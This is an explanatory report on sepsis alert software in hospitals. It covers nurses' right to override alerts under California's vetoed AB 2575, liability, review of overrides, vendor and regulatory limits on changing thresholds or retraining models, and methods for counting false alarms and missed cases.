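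After the coalition wrote on August 18, legislators amended the bill three more times before passing it on August 31. The final text addresses much of the coalition's objection. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within the limits of their licence and follow the employer's written policies. When the commissioner investigated a complaint, the employer could have offered evidence that it acted for another reason, including a worker's failure in one of those duties. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says the bill would have prohibited adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", but that is true only if the employer acted solely because of the override. If a nurse dismissed an alert without examining the patient, the employer could still have disciplined the nurse for the missed examination.

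Under the exception for written policies, a policy did not count as one staff had to follow if it required them to accept a system's output or barred them from overriding it. This would have been hard to apply to the lactate protocol. A nurse could argue that the protocol forced her to defer to the score. The hospital could reply that it was an ordinary testing rule that used a score as its trigger, just as another rule might use a temperature of 38.5°C. The bill did not specify which reading was correct, and many sepsis protocols would have raised the same question.

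Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them, but he considered the "solely" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) also reports that he objected to having the commissioner decide questions about clinical standards.

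To avoid this problem, the bill required the commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. But the two questions are hard to separate when the override is the alleged mistake. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse and says that no competent nurse would have dismissed the alert. The commissioner would have to decide whether this was the real reason or an excuse, which would be difficult without some idea of whether it was medically plausible. A future bill could let the commissioner ask the nursing board about medical plausibility but still decide the employer's motive.

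The word "solely" would also have disappointed many nurses, because employers rarely discipline someone for a single stated reason. A hospital that wanted to punish an override could have cited a late chart entry or a missed call. The bill was therefore weaker than either side suggested. After the veto, National Nurses United claimed in a release carried by Targeted News Service that hospitals now had "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That overstates the veto's effect, because AB 1979 and the existing standard of care still apply, but nurses did lose the one provision that would have let them challenge such discipline directly.

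Another new law, SB 947, gives clinicians a little protection. From July 2027, it will stop employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone. Holland & Knight explains that a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. The law concerns software that rates employees. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), a Kaiser worker who answers patients' calls says that, because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. SB 947 would apply to a hospital that used a similar system to rate nurses on how they respond to alerts. It would not protect a nurse whose manager read the chart and concluded that she should have followed the alert.

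### Who pays when staff follow a wrong alert?

A clinician can also be blamed for following an alert. Suppose a model wrongly labels a patient as septic, the staff act on the alert, and the treatment injures him. He sues the hospital and the company that made the model. Either might argue that the nurse or doctor should have overridden the alert, and that this failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. If the argument succeeds, the defendant owes nothing for its own mistake.

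California law already prevents those who develop, modify or use AI from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still blame the person who failed to stop it. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from arguing that a superseding cause relieved them of liability.

The bill would only have stopped the company from using the doctor's mistake to escape liability altogether. The company could still have argued that the alert did not cause the injury, that other people shared the fault, or that it had taken reasonable precautions and warned the hospital about the system's limits. A jury might have decided that the company was mostly at fault and the doctor partly at fault. The bill did not apply to negligence suits against individual licensed clinicians, so it gave doctors and nurses no immunity.

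This part of the bill was better justified than its critics allowed. The company and the hospital can test the model on thousands of past patients, while a nurse sees one score at a time. If her failure to catch a fault removes their liability, they have less reason to find it first. Nonalgorithmic notes that the governor's veto message did not discuss the provision, so his reasons for rejecting it are unclear.

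### How a hospital can review overrides fairly

The hospital coalition was right that someone should be able to examine overrides. A nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at patients is dangerous, and when everyone on a ward does it, no single nurse will report the problem. It is hard to examine these decisions without teaching staff that obeying the alert is always the safest choice.

Hospitals most often review a decision after a patient has come to harm, which gives a distorted picture of overrides. In the hypothetical ward described earlier, the low threshold produced 300 alerts, 260 of them false alarms. If staff had overridden all 300, a review of harmed patients would have found up to 40 bad decisions and none of the 260 cases in which the patient did not deteriorate. Staff would conclude from such a review that overriding is reckless, although most of the alerts were wrong.

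A fairer review would take a random sample of alerts, including those that staff followed. For each one, reviewers would check whether the clinician examined the patient, what information she had at the time, and whether she recorded a reason, told the doctor and arranged to check again. The sample should include patients who did well, because a careless override can turn out to be harmless.

Suppose two nurses override alerts on the same evening. One examines her patient, finds a likely explanation for his fever, calls the doctor and checks him again an hour later, but he develops sepsis the next day. The other dismisses the alert without seeing her patient, who goes home well. A hospital that looks only at outcomes will question the first nurse, when a review of how each decision was made would lead it to question the second.

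The two kinds of review can also have different consequences. A hospital can use the random sample to improve the alert and staff training, and keep the results out of personnel files. If the sample reveals serious neglect, a separate process can deal with it under the normal rules for clinical errors. Any discipline would then be for failing to assess a patient, which the nurse had a duty to do with or without an alert. The final text of AB 2575 would not have prevented this, though the coalition could fairly reply that hospitals would still have had to defend themselves against complaints.

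Without a new law, California hospitals can adopt a policy stating that an override is not in itself misconduct and that no protocol requires staff to accept a score they have good reason to doubt. The Joint Commission's rule against retaliation covers a nurse who reports a bad alert, but it does not clearly protect one who acts against an alert she doubts before anyone has investigated it.

Reviews of individual overrides are separate from the use of override logs to measure how an alert performs, which raises problems of its own.

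### Why a right to override is a weak safeguard

Even a clinician with time, information and no fear of punishment may not notice that the software is wrong. People tend to give automated advice too much weight and to stop looking for evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias.

Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, cited a 2023 experiment in a statement that the Medical Board of California reproduces. According to the statement, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% in the comparison to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model. A carefully designed model could improve accuracy slightly for certain disorders.

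The clinicians got about 11 more diagnoses wrong in every 100 when the model gave biased advice, even though they were free to disagree with it. If they had recognised the bias and ignored the advice, their accuracy would have stayed at about 73%.

The experiment used written cases, so its numbers may not apply to a ward. A nurse at the bedside can talk to the patient and recheck his pulse, which should make a wrong alert easier to spot. She may also be looking after other patients, which makes one harder to spot. The model in the experiment was also systematically biased, while a typical sepsis alert is wrong more often but less consistently.

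Automation bias and alert fatigue can occur in the same hospital, though they may seem contradictory. Staff may stop checking a tool that is usually right and stop reading alerts from one that is usually wrong, because they respond to the tool's reputation more than to the patient.

The absence of an alert can mislead staff in a similar way. A nurse worried about a patient may be reassured because no alert has appeared, although the model missed him. AB 1979's duty applies when a system's output informs care, so it is unclear whether the duty would cover a case with no alert to override. A hospital can address this gap by stating in its own policy that staff may call the rapid response team whatever the score.

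All this weakens the argument that a faulty model is safe because licensed staff make the final decision. Staff will catch some of the model's mistakes, but a hospital that relies on them to catch the rest is using its nurses as a substitute for testing the software.

### Designs that leave room for judgment

A hospital can make independent judgment easier by changing what staff see and when. For example, it can ask nurses to record how worried they are about a patient before the software shows them the score. The score then can't influence their opinion, and the hospital learns whether the model finds patients whom nurses would have missed.

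The drawback is the extra work. In the hypothetical ward, asking for an assessment only when an alert fires would mean 100 assessments at the high threshold, but the alert would reveal that the score was high. To get an independent opinion, the hospital would have to ask about all 1,000 patients. That may be reasonable if nurses can add one click to the observations they already record, or if the hospital does it for a few weeks as a test. It makes little sense in an emergency, when the priority is to get to the patient. Ochsner's three questions for nurses are a compromise, because the nurse considers the signs of infection for herself, but only after seeing the alert.

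Another option is to make declining an alert as easy as accepting it. If accepting takes one click and declining takes a typed explanation, busy staff will accept alerts they doubt. A short list of reasons to choose from, with room for a comment, would solve most of this problem. A doctor should also be able to record that an alert is wrong now without silencing a later one that may be right. Ochsner's design does not always allow this.

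Staff would also find it easier to disagree with a tool if they knew more about it. The April version of AB 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff about each system and that they could override it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). By June, the bill would instead have required hospitals to provide a list of their systems on request, with summaries of each one's intended use, known risks, validation and method of producing outputs, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). The coalition complained that the required fields assumed every tool was a modern AI model and would produce useless paperwork for older ones. Legislators dropped the disclosure duties before the final vote.

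Even the June version would not have required a hospital to tell nurses what share of the alerts on their own ward were correct. That figure would probably help them more than a summary of how the model was validated elsewhere. A hospital could include it in the alert, for example "about 1 in 6 patients with this score had sepsis", if someone kept it up to date.

A third approach is to have another clinician review alerts before they reach ward staff. In Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, remote nurses screen alerts about patients who may be deteriorating, similar to Duke's rapid response nurses. A nurse whose main job is reviewing alerts has more time to read the record and soon learns which kinds are usually false. Ward staff then hear from a colleague who can explain the concern and listen to their reasons for disagreeing.

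A remote nurse can't see the patient, and any alert she dismisses may never reach someone who can. Suppose a low threshold produces 300 alerts, 40 of them true, and misses 10 cases. If remote nurses removed 200 of the 260 false alarms and 4 of the true alerts, the ward would receive 96 alerts, 36 of them correct. The positive predictive value would rise from 13% to about 38%, but missed cases would rise from 10 to 14. Ward staff would welcome the change and have no way of knowing about the four patients whose true alerts were dismissed, so the hospital would need to store all dismissed alerts and check what happened to each patient.

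## What do vendors and regulators let a hospital change?

A hospital's governance committee can change only the settings that the hospital controls. When the hospital buys a tool, the vendor has already fixed many settings through the software and the contract, and medical device law limits how far anyone may alter the model afterwards.

Epic's public position is that customers are responsible for setting alert thresholds. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a 2021 company statement that each health system must balance missed cases against false alarms "for each type of user". Epic was responding to University of Michigan researchers who had tested the first version of its sepsis model with an alert threshold of 6. Epic considered 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and a higher threshold suitable for ward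 doctors and nurses.

The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. At that setting, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. A higher threshold could not have found any of the missed patients, so adjusting the threshold doesn't make up for a model that ranks patients badly.

### What stays with the vendor

Epic's first model was a type of logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a weight and combines the weighted inputs into a score. A hospital that buys such a model can usually choose the alert threshold and who sees the alert, but it usually can't add an input, such as a new blood test, or change a weight.

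The hospital also can't change what the vendor trained the model to predict, and adjusting the alert threshold can't correct a flaw in that target. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, objected that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

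Some vendors let hospitals change more. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had tuned Epic's revised model to their own past patients, and Singh credited Epic with letting hospitals run their own models inside its record system. A hospital with data scientists can use these options, but a small one may be able to adjust little beyond the alert threshold and who receives the alerts.

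Vendors usually also control when an update is ready and what it contains. Suppose a hospital alerts on scores of 30 or more, and 100 of its 1,000 patients reach that score. The vendor then releases an update that raises most patients' scores slightly, and 180 of the same patients reach 30. The hospital now gets 80 more alerts, even though it has not changed its threshold and its committee has not voted on a change. An update that lowers scores is more dangerous, because staff may welcome the drop in alerts and not question it.

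A hospital's control over model updates depends on how the vendor delivers them. Many organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the revised one came out, which suggests they could delay the switch. A hospital that sends its data to a model on the vendor's servers may not be able to delay an update, because the vendor can replace the model for every customer at once.

### Terms to settle before signing

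Hospitals rarely publish their contracts with vendors, so outsiders can't tell how many have secured the terms that matter for a later change. Four are worth asking for:

- **Notice of updates.** The vendor should say in advance what will change, and allow enough time for the hospital to run the new version silently beside the old one. A notice that arrives on the day of the update only helps to explain the alerts afterwards.
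- **Version history.** Each stored score should carry the version that produced it. Otherwise a reviewer who finds more missed cases in March than in February can't tell whether the patients changed or the model did.
- **Access to scores.** The hospital needs every score, including those below the threshold, in a form it can export and compare with patient outcomes. A vendor that supplies only a list of alerts has left out the patients among whom the missed cases are hidden.
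- **The right to stop.** The hospital should be able to pause or withdraw the alert without a penalty and without losing other functions of the record system. It should also keep the stored scores after the contract ends.

The hospital's right to turn off an alert needs careful wording, because a contract may allow it at any time but still charge the full fee until the end of a five-year term. The hospital can then act safely in an emergency but has a financial reason to turn the alert back on. A vendor can fairly ask to recover its installation costs, and a fixed exit fee agreed at the start would cover them without causing a dispute over each pause.

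### When the software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a law of 2016 took some decision support software out of that category. In guidance reissued on January 29, 2026, FDA (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to escape device regulation:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
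2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not give a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alerts fail this test. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. FDA reasons that this software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because it supports an urgent decision, which leaves too little time to review the basis for the alert.

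| What the software does | How FDA treats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff | Device | Specific output and an urgent decision |
| Finds signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff | Device | The same, and repeated readings form a pattern |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to review the basis |
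| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | One appropriate output and no urgent decision |
| Warns that two drugs interact | Not a device if the professional can review the basis | Provides information for a decision |

The 2026 revision eased the rules for software that gives a single output. If only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. A single risk score can qualify, but a sepsis alert can't, because it also fails the fourth condition.

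It is still debatable whether some software counts as a device. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth condition. It is also unclear whether vital signs taken every few hours, as they are on many wards, count as a pattern. Under the guidance, hourly readings do, but routine readings at separate clinical encounters generally don't.

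California's AB 1979 relies on clinicians' independent judgment to keep urgent alerting tools safe, but FDA regulates these alerts partly because it thinks clinicians under time pressure can't exercise that judgment properly.

The guidance is not legally binding, and it classifies functions rather than named products. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert should therefore ask the vendor whether FDA has cleared or approved it and for what use or, if FDA has not, why the vendor thinks it needs no clearance.

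A hospital that builds its own model is in a less certain position. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. The proposal makes sense for a hospital such as Duke, which can monitor its own model closely, but it makes less sense once that hospital shares the model with others that lack its staff.

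### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that significantly alters a cleared device must normally make a new submission to FDA first. This is slow for a model that needs regular updates, so in 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

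Suppose a vendor's plan allows it to retrain a sepsis model once a year, provided the new version catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test set without more false alarms than before. The vendor can release a version under the plan if it catches 83% of cases and false alarms haven't increased, but not if it catches only 78%. If FDA cleared the model only for adults, the vendor also can't use the plan to extend it to children.

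The plan authorizes only the manufacturer to make the changes. It can allow different changes at different sites, so a vendor could include local tuning, but a hospital that retrained the model on its own would be acting outside the plan. These plans may also lead to more frequent updates, and an update that passes the vendor's tests can still make a hospital's alert threshold unsuitable. The right to advance notice therefore matters more for a device with a plan than for one that never changes.

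### Does a new threshold stay within the labelled use?

A device's labelling states what the device is for and how to use it. If the labelling lets hospitals set the alert threshold between 20 and 50, moving it from 30 to 40 is ordinary use. If the manufacturer tested the device at 30 and the instructions give only that value, a hospital that alerts at 40 is using the device in a way FDA has not reviewed.

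The change may still be legal. FDA mainly regulates manufacturers and generally lets clinicians decide how to use a legally marketed device for their patients. But under its rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or intended use is a remanufacturer and has some of a manufacturer's duties. It is hard to call a hospital a remanufacturer for adjusting a threshold setting that the vendor built for customers, but much easier if the hospital rewrites the software to get around a fixed threshold.

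The January guidance concerns which software is a device and doesn't settle these cases, so it is practical for a hospital to get the permitted range in writing. A vendor that tells customers to set their own thresholds should be willing to say which values it has tested and what sensitivity it found at each. Without that information, the hospital is free to choose a threshold but must produce all the evidence itself.

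Changing who receives a tool's output can raise the same question. Suppose the labelling describes a score that a specialist nurse reviews before anyone acts, and the hospital starts sending it straight to ward staff with an instruction to begin treatment. The threshold is the same, but the hospital has removed a check that the manufacturer may have relied on when it tested the tool.

### The federal transparency rule

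Until now, federal certification rules have given hospitals in the United States another source of information about prediction tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and many hospitals need a certified system to avoid lower Medicare payments. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC's 2023 transparency rule would require developers of certified decision support tools to give certain users information on how to use a tool, its known risks, and how the developer maintains and updates it. The requirement took effect at the end of 2024.

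ONC has now repealed these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and to cut the "model card" requirements from the decision support criterion. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on October 28, 2026. It removes only 14 criteria but still cuts the model card requirements. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule drops every requirement to disclose the background of a decision support tool, as well as developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and some provisions follow on January 1, 2027.

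Vendors can still supply the same information after the repeal. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. Hospitals now have to negotiate for the disclosure they could once expect from a certified product. Large health systems can probably get it, but a small hospital that buys a standard package has less bargaining power.

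ONC could have kept the duty to disclose model updates and repealed the other disclosure requirements. A hospital needs to know when a model is updated so that it can decide whether its threshold is still right. The case for repeal was that disclosures nobody reads waste money. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports an official estimate that the rule as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion.

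### What SB 503 adds in California

California has moved in the opposite direction. The governor signed SB 503 and vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. SB 503 covers the same kinds of AI system as AB 1979 but concerns biased impacts, which it defines as harm to a person based on a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and the hospitals that use their systems must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts. For each such system, the developer must describe the intended uses and risks, summarise the training data, explain how it evaluated performance, and recommend how to monitor the system. The hospital can get these documents at sale or on request, and the developer must make them available again when it releases a material update. This restores part of what the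 federal repeal removed, but only for systems with an identified risk of bias. The law doesn't require the developer to warn hospitals before the update.

Hospitals must "regularly monitor" the same systems and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risk. The law doesn't specify how often to monitor or what to measure. It also doesn't require hospitals to count all missed cases, so a tool that performs equally badly for everyone could pass.

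Even so, the duty can be relevant to a change of threshold. Suppose the 50 patients who deteriorate in the hypothetical ward described earlier are 25 men and 25 women. At the low threshold, the model finds 20 of each. At the high threshold, it finds 15 men but only 10 women, because its scores for women who deteriorate tend to be slightly lower.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
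| Men found | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Women found | 20 of 25 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

A hospital that checked for bias only when it installed the tool would have found none. It would have to repeat the check after raising the threshold to see that the tool now misses more women. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference, so the hospital would need to look at more patients before drawing a conclusion.

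A hospital can also be a developer under SB 503 if it "substantially modifies" a system for commercial or public use. The law doesn't define the phrase. A new threshold is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but retraining might. A hospital that develops a system for internal use doesn't have to write the full documentation if it already has equivalent information readily available.

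### The European Union

The EU regulates sepsis alerts under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation generally treats software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment as a device that needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI medical devices that need this assessment as "high-risk", which places duties on both the company that provides the system and the hospital that deploys it.

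The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Requiring authority goes beyond the Joint Commission's AI guidance, but the Act doesn't specify whether a ward nurse, a model owner or a committee should be able to stop alerts for the whole hospital.

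Hospitals must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system, monitor it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Staff who notice that a sepsis alert has stopped receiving blood results would have a strong case for suspending it. An ordinary run of false alarms would be harder to classify as such a risk, because every sepsis model produces some.

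A hospital takes on the duties of a provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Changing a threshold within the range the provider assessed should not qualify, but retraining the model on local patients could, unless the provider had planned for it. The hospital would then have to document, test and assess the system much as a company does. The device regulation has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance, but it exempts, under strict conditions, devices that a hospital makes and uses itself.

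The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulation already applies, so the delay does not by itself allow a hospital to retrain a purchased model.

### England

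In England, the standard DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy health software, and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the manufacturers. DCB0160 requires a hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with experience and training in risk management.

The officer makes sure the hospital identifies how the software could harm patients, judges how likely and how serious each harm is, and puts controls in place. The hospital records this in a hazard log and explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must revisit both when it changes the system.

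Suppose a hospital wants to raise the threshold of its sepsis alert. The hazard is that a patient with sepsis no longer triggers an alert and gets antibiotics late. One control might be the early warning score that nurses still calculate by hand. The officer would ask whether that score would catch the patients who fall between the old and new thresholds, and whether nurses complete it on time at night. If nobody knows, the hospital has a reason to check before changing the threshold.

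Michigan Medicine's charter has no equivalent step. The English standard makes the officer responsible for the safety process but does not automatically let them switch off an alert. The organisation's management still decides whether to deploy or stop a system. The process is also less useful if the officer has too little time for it, and one person may cover dozens of systems.

### How the rules differ by type of change

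The table assumes a purchased sepsis alert that counts as a medical device. The EU column includes AI Act duties that do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

| Change | Vendor | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Usually a customer setting | Ordinary use within the labelled range, less certain outside it | Allowed within the provider's instructions | Review the hazard log and safety case first |
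| Change the recipient | Usually a customer setting | Check the intended users in the labelling | Check the instructions and who has oversight | Reassess the risks and train the new recipients |
| Pause alerts | Usually possible, though fees may continue | No general need for FDA's permission | Required if the system appears to present a risk | Assess what replaces the alert |
| Retrain the model | Often impossible without the vendor | The manufacturer needs an authorized plan or, for a significant change, a new submission | May give the hospital a provider's duties | New safety work by the manufacturer and the hospital |
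| Withdraw the tool | Depends on the exit terms | No general need for FDA's permission | No approval needed, but reporting duties may remain | Assess the risk of removal and update the records |

Regulators make it much harder for a hospital to retrain a model than to turn off its alerts. This is sensible in an emergency, when a hospital must be able to stop a faulty tool without outside permission. But staff may come to depend on an alert after years of working with it, and turning it off can then leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never installed it. Of the rules compared here, only the English standard routinely requires hospitals to assess that risk.

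## How are false alarms and missed cases counted?

A hospital that wants to change or defend an alert needs to know how often the alert is wrong. Staff can count the false alarms by looking up each patient in the alert log, but the log leaves out most missed cases because those patients never triggered an alert.

In the hypothetical ward described earlier, the log at the high threshold lists 100 patients, of whom 25 deteriorated, so the positive predictive value is 25%. Another 25 patients deteriorated among the 900 without an alert, and nobody can calculate sensitivity without finding them. Incident reports are unlikely to help. Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that even when an injury is obviously linked to the software, a report doesn't always reach the FDA.

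### What the hospital needs to record

To count both kinds of error, a hospital needs a record for every patient the model scores, with or without an alert.

| Item | What the hospital can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Every score, with its time | Which patients fell just short of an alert, and what another threshold would have done |
| Model version and threshold in force | Whether a change in the counts came from the patients or from the software |
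| Time of the alert and who received it | Whether it reached someone who could act |
| Response, with its time | Whether staff examined the patient or only closed the message |
| Reason for disagreement | Whether staff thought the alert was wrong, late or a duplicate |
| Times of first tests and treatments | Whether staff had already spotted the problem |
| Outcome, judged without sight of the score | Whether the patient really had the condition |

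A log needs separate entries for when a score crosses the threshold and when someone sees the alert. At Harris Health, the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the chart, so a score could cross the threshold at 2 a.m. and remain unseen until 5 a.m. If the log recorded only the earlier time, the alert would appear to have given clinicians three more hours of warning than they had.

The person who judges the outcome shouldn't know the model's score, because many cases are ambiguous. A reviewer who reads about a fever and a slightly raised lactate is more likely to call it sepsis after seeing a score of 60 than after seeing a score of 3, which makes the model look better than it is. A nurse's note may also mention the alert, so a colleague has to remove such passages before the review.

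### Sampling the patients without an alert

Reading all 900 charts of unalerted patients would give an exact count of missed cases, but few hospitals can spare the time. Reviewing a random sample is faster. Suppose reviewers pick 180 of the 900 charts at random and find that 5 of those 180 patients deteriorated.

- Share of the sample that deteriorated: 5 ÷ 180 = 2.8%
- Estimated missed cases among all 900: 900 × 5 ÷ 180 = 25
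- Estimated sensitivity: 25 ÷ (25 + 25) = 50%

The estimate is correct here, but the reviewers can't know that, because another sample of 180 might have contained 2 missed cases or 9. If the ward had only 9 missed cases in total, a sample of this size would include 5 or more of them less than 2.5% of the time. If the ward had 54, the sample would include 5 or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 10 to 53 missed cases. With 25 true alerts, the interval for sensitivity runs from 32% (25 ÷ 78) to 71% (25 ÷ 35).

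Whether an interval this wide is useful depends on the decision. If the hospital had agreed that the alert should catch at least 80% of cases, the sample is enough to show that it doesn't. If the agreed figure was 60%, the alert may or may not meet it, and a committee that lowered the threshold on this evidence could be adding false alarms when the alert was already good enough. The sample also can't show whether a recent change made things worse, unless the effect was very large.

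If the ward ran the same review for six months and kept finding missed cases at the same rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 42% to 59%. But the months can be combined only if the model and threshold stayed the same.

Reviewers can also make the estimate more precise by sampling a larger share of the patients with scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 20 of the 25 missed cases are among the 150 patients in that group, and the other 5 are among the 750 with lower scores. Reviewing 80 charts from the smaller group and 100 from the larger takes the same effort as before, but cuts the margin of error by about 30%. Each missed case found in the smaller group then counts as about 1.9 missed cases, and each one found in the larger group counts as 7.5. Skipping the low scorers altogether would be a mistake, because they include the patients whose risk the model underestimated most.

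### Who counts as a case?

The counts above depend on how the condition is defined, and sepsis has several definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common ones to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under one based on the rules for US hospital quality reporting. A hospital that switched definitions would get new totals for false alarms and missed cases even though the tool's scores had not changed.

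All automatic definitions depend on what staff did and recorded. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually apply it to records, requires both a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 study of four health systems therefore left out sepsis that nobody treated. The study would count an alert for such a patient as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as correct. Only a person reading the chart might find these cases, so even a hospital that counts automatically should have someone check a sample of charts by hand.

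The definition also sets the deadline for an alert to count as timely, and that deadline may be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Most studies would count an alert two hours before the patient met the definition as an early warning, even though these clinicians would consider it late.

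Another choice is whether to count patients or predictions. At Tufts Medicine, Tuttle and colleagues did both with the same silent scores and threshold of 25. The positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospital stay, or about 6 false alerts for every true one. It was 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted each prediction and allowed eight hours for sepsis to appear.

The gap arises partly because a count per stay includes only alerts from the last eight hours before sepsis in patients who develop it. If a patient triggers four alerts on Monday and a fifth in the eight hours before developing sepsis on Thursday, the count includes one true alert and leaves out the first four. The count per stay is useful to a committee that wants to know how many patients the tool found. The count per prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it changes with the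 length of time allowed between an alert and sepsis.

### The Michigan validation of Epic's first model

The study that drew the most attention to missed cases tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Because they had scores for every patient, they could look for sepsis among patients without an alert. The paper's totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

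| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed 67% of cases. It alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so its positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%. An editorial by Habib (2021) also gives a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. A tool that never alerted would have had a negative predictive value of 93%, because 93% of all the hospitalisations were free of sepsis.

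The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff were slow to treat, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. The other 660 true alerts were for patients who received antibiotics promptly anyway. The model therefore flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Besides objecting to the threshold, Epic said that the study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before launch. According to Jercich, the company also said the model would probably have caught the same 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. Earlier antibiotics for 183 people would be a real benefit, but only if staff had acted on those alerts among nearly 7,000.

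The objection that the set-up was hypothetical is weaker. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) state in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's own operations committee chose the threshold of 6 and that the hospital used it to generate alerts.

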